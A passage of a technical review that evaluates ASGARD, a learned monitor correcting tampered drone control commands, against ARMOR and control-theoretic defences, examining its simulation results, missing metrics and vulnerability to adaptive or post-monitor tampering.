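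A simpler design would run a second copy of the policy instead of the monitor. If the policy adds no random noise in flight, the copy would reproduce the original command exactly, even after an attacker had overwritten it. Any difference between the copy's command and the overwritten one would reveal the attack. The copy would need the same latent and the same protection as the monitor. Salehi and Pattabiraman don't test this design, so it is unclear what the learned monitor adds.

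### Results in the simulator

All the experiments use one simulated quadcopter. The table gives the percentage of missions completed, followed by the percentage that ended in a crash.

| Altered command | Bias range and longest attack | Plain controller | ARMOR | ASGARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | ±4, 90 seconds | 18 / 69 | 25 / 57 | 95 / 0 |
| Roll | ±1, 90 seconds | 19 / 80 | 23 / 75 | 94 / 0 |
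| Thrust | ±5, 120 seconds | 61 / 3 | 68 / 0 | 97 / 0 |
| Gain | ±15, 150 seconds | 64 / 35 | 85 / 14 | 94 / 0 |
| All four | ±1, 60 seconds | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 67 / 10 |

On average over the four attacks on a single command, the plain controller completes 40.5% of missions, ARMOR 50% and ASGARD 95%. ASGARD's advantage is largest for attacks on pitch and roll. Against attacks on gain, ARMOR already completes 85% of missions without a monitor.

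ARMOR was designed on the assumption that attackers could not compromise the actuators, but for this comparison Salehi and Pattabiraman retrained it under attacks on commands and gave its teacher the same privileged information. Its low scores suggest that this kind of training is not enough without a correction step. ARMOR also needed about 10 million training steps to reach a reward of 4,000, while ASGARD reached 4,500 in under 2 million.

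The paper does not test ASGARD against two more relevant methods that it cites, the action-robust training of Tessler's group and the adversarial training of Tan's group, both designed for altered commands. It relies instead on ARMOR's record of outperforming adversarial training, which comes from attacks on sensors. In those attacks, Dash and colleagues (ICRA, 2026) report an average completion rate of 88% for ARMOR and 83% for Pinto's method.

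The sizes of the attacks are hard to judge because the paper gives neither units nor the normal range of each command. It also omits the number of missions each percentage is based on. With 100 missions, for example, the 95% confidence interval around the 67% result would run from about 58% to 76%.

The paper's "state drift" figures don't fit its definition of success. State drift is the drone's average distance from its waypoint during the attack, and a mission succeeds if the drone gets within 5 metres of the waypoint without crashing first. Under the combined attack, the plain controller's drift was only 0.36 metres, yet it failed every mission. The drift figures probably measure something else, so the completion and crash rates are better evidence.

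### False corrections and computing cost

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots controlled by large AI models, recommends that tests of runtime monitors report five things together: the gain in safety, success on ordinary tasks, delay, how often the monitor intervenes, and how well the robot recovers. ASGARD's evaluation is incomplete by this standard.

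Because the monitor replaces every command, it would be useful to know how far its output strays from the correct command when there is no attack. Salehi and Pattabiraman report neither this error nor the completion rate without an attack. ASGARD does earn about the same reward as the plain controller in unattacked training, which suggests that false corrections do little harm. But without the attack-free completion rate, we can't tell whether the attacks caused the 5% of failures.

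The ASGARD paper calls the monitor lightweight but gives no running time for it or for the recurrent encoder, which also has to run at every step. In *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots*, Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2016) did measure the running time of their model, which predicts the effect of each motor command before the robot executes it. It took 0.011 milliseconds of a 1-millisecond control cycle. Their detector caught harmful commands with an average accuracy of 90%, and they tested it on a real robot.

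As of early October 2026, ASGARD appears to have no public code and no independent replication. The code for ARMOR is public.

### Commands that the attacker never altered in training

Salehi and Pattabiraman also trained both defences against attacks on a single command and tested them against attacks on the other three. The table gives the percentage of missions completed.

| Attack in training | Attack in the test | ARMOR | ASGARD |
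|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Roll | 18 | 80 |
| Pitch | Thrust | 50 | 60 |
| Pitch | Gain | 80 | 91 |
| Gain | Pitch | 16 | 44 |
| Gain | Roll | 14 | 81 |
| Gain | Thrust | 64 | 96 |

On average, ASGARD completed 1.6 times as many missions as ARMOR after training on pitch and 2.4 times as many after training on gain. The paper's summary rounds these figures up to two to three times.

These results are better than the weighted-average model predicts. A monitor that has only seen attacks on pitch could copy the other three commands and make no errors in training, but it would offer no protection when an attacker alters roll. Evidently, either ASGARD's monitor learned something more general or its policy became better at recovering through feedback. The paper doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Doing so would require comparing the monitor's output with the correct command. The 44%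 for pitch shows that the protection does not always carry over.

In another test, the bias grew gradually, either continuously or in steps. ASGARD completed every mission, while ARMOR crashed in every one. These attacks had no detector to evade, although the paper calls them stealthy. The reported test covers only roll. Gradual growth gives an attacker no obvious advantage against a monitor that can recompute each command from the latent.

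### An attacker who knows about the monitor

The simulated attacks follow preset ranges and patterns. None is optimized to find the bias that would mislead the monitor most, whereas Lee and colleagues optimized their attacks against a policy. A bias that works well against the monitor may exist, because the monitor takes the received command as an input and neural networks can be very sensitive to small input changes.

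Existing defences for observations could help here, because the altered command is now an input to the monitor's network, which the designer can train to be insensitive to it. If the monitor's output changed by at most 0.02 for each unit of change in the received command, a pitch bias of 4 could shift the executed command by at most 0.08. The designer could encourage this insensitivity with a smoothness penalty and then verify the limit mathematically, which is easier for a small network. Salehi and Pattabiraman give no such limit.

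The monitor also doesn't help if the attacker alters its output. The corrected command changes at every step, so by the paper's own reasoning it has to sit in writable memory. Salehi and Pattabiraman claim only that the monitor's position shortens the time available for tampering, and a short time may be enough. Alemzadeh and colleagues altered a surgical robot's motor commands after its software had checked them, and the robot's arms jumped abruptly.

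If tampering occurs after the monitor, the drone can rely only on feedback. ARMOR's results give a rough idea of how well it would perform. In those results, the drone completed half of its missions with one altered command and none with four. ASGARD might do worse, because its policy was trained with corrected commands and its record of executed commands would be wrong. Moving the monitor into the motor drive would expose less of the command path, but the monitor would then need a secure copy of the latent.

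The latent and the 80-step history also change constantly, so read-only memory can't protect them either. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) combines runtime monitoring with seL4, a small operating-system kernel that isolates a drone's programs from one another. If this isolation covered the whole path from the policy to the motors, an attacker could no longer use a flaw in another program to alter the commands, and the drone would have less need for a correcting network.

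False sensor readings would also get past the monitor, because the policy and the monitor would work from the same wrong latent and agree on the wrong command. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) studies a related problem in mobile phone networks, where a monitor switches from a learned controller to a trusted one. It examines whether the monitor can detect when to switch if its measurements are false.

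### Other runtime defences and their guarantees

The survey of robots controlled by large AI models describes runtime checks on a robot's actions as the most crowded area of defence, but the monitors it covers mostly look for unsafe or failed actions and would not restore an altered command. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) does replace actions, but it defends against a backdoored policy, which has a hidden behaviour that a trigger activates. It compares the policy's actions with a record of normal ones and intervenes after a persistent deviation. ASGARD relies on a trustworthy policy, so it could not correct a backdoored one.

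ASGARD has no stability guarantee. A low average error in the monitor's output does not rule out one very bad command at a critical moment. Two control-theory papers from 2026 prove more about drones under attack, but they use mathematical models of the drone and no learned policy.

Mahmood, Ali and Akhtar (2026), in *Path Invariance of a Quadrotor System under Cyber Attacks with Theoretical Guarantees*, assume the attacker has complete control of one rotor. A speed sensor on the motor shows how hard that rotor is pushing, and the controller adjusts the other three. They prove that a drone that starts close enough to its path converges to the path and stays on it, although the controller gives up control of which way the drone faces. In simulation, the drone followed its path even when the controller's values for mass and inertia were slightly wrong.

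The proof does not account for the limits of the rotors. The simulated drone weighs 10.8 newtons, and each rotor can produce up to 8 newtons of thrust. The rotor opposite the captured one has to match its thrust to keep the drone level. If the captured rotor produces more than 5.4 newtons, the two together exceed the drone's weight, so the drone can't hover level even with the other two rotors off.

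*Resilient Control Lyapunov Function-based Quadratic Program for Quadrotors Under Cyberattacks* (Wang, Tasneem and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller for a drone that has already lost two opposite rotors. The attacker adds a growing error to an intermediate command from which the drone calculates its rotor speeds. To counter this, the controller uses a compensating term that keeps growing as long as the drone is off course. At each step, it finds the commands that satisfy a stability condition containing this term and chooses the one closest to the ordinary command. Wang and colleagues prove that the tracking error eventually stays within a fixed bound, even if the attack grows exponentially. In their one simulated scenario, the drone crashed with the ordinary controller but hovered about 0.2 metres from its target altitude with the resilient one.

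This compensation is applied before the attacker tampers with the command, so unlike ASGARD's monitor, it doesn't need a secure component between the attacker and the motors. But it works only if the attacker adds to the command rather than replacing it.
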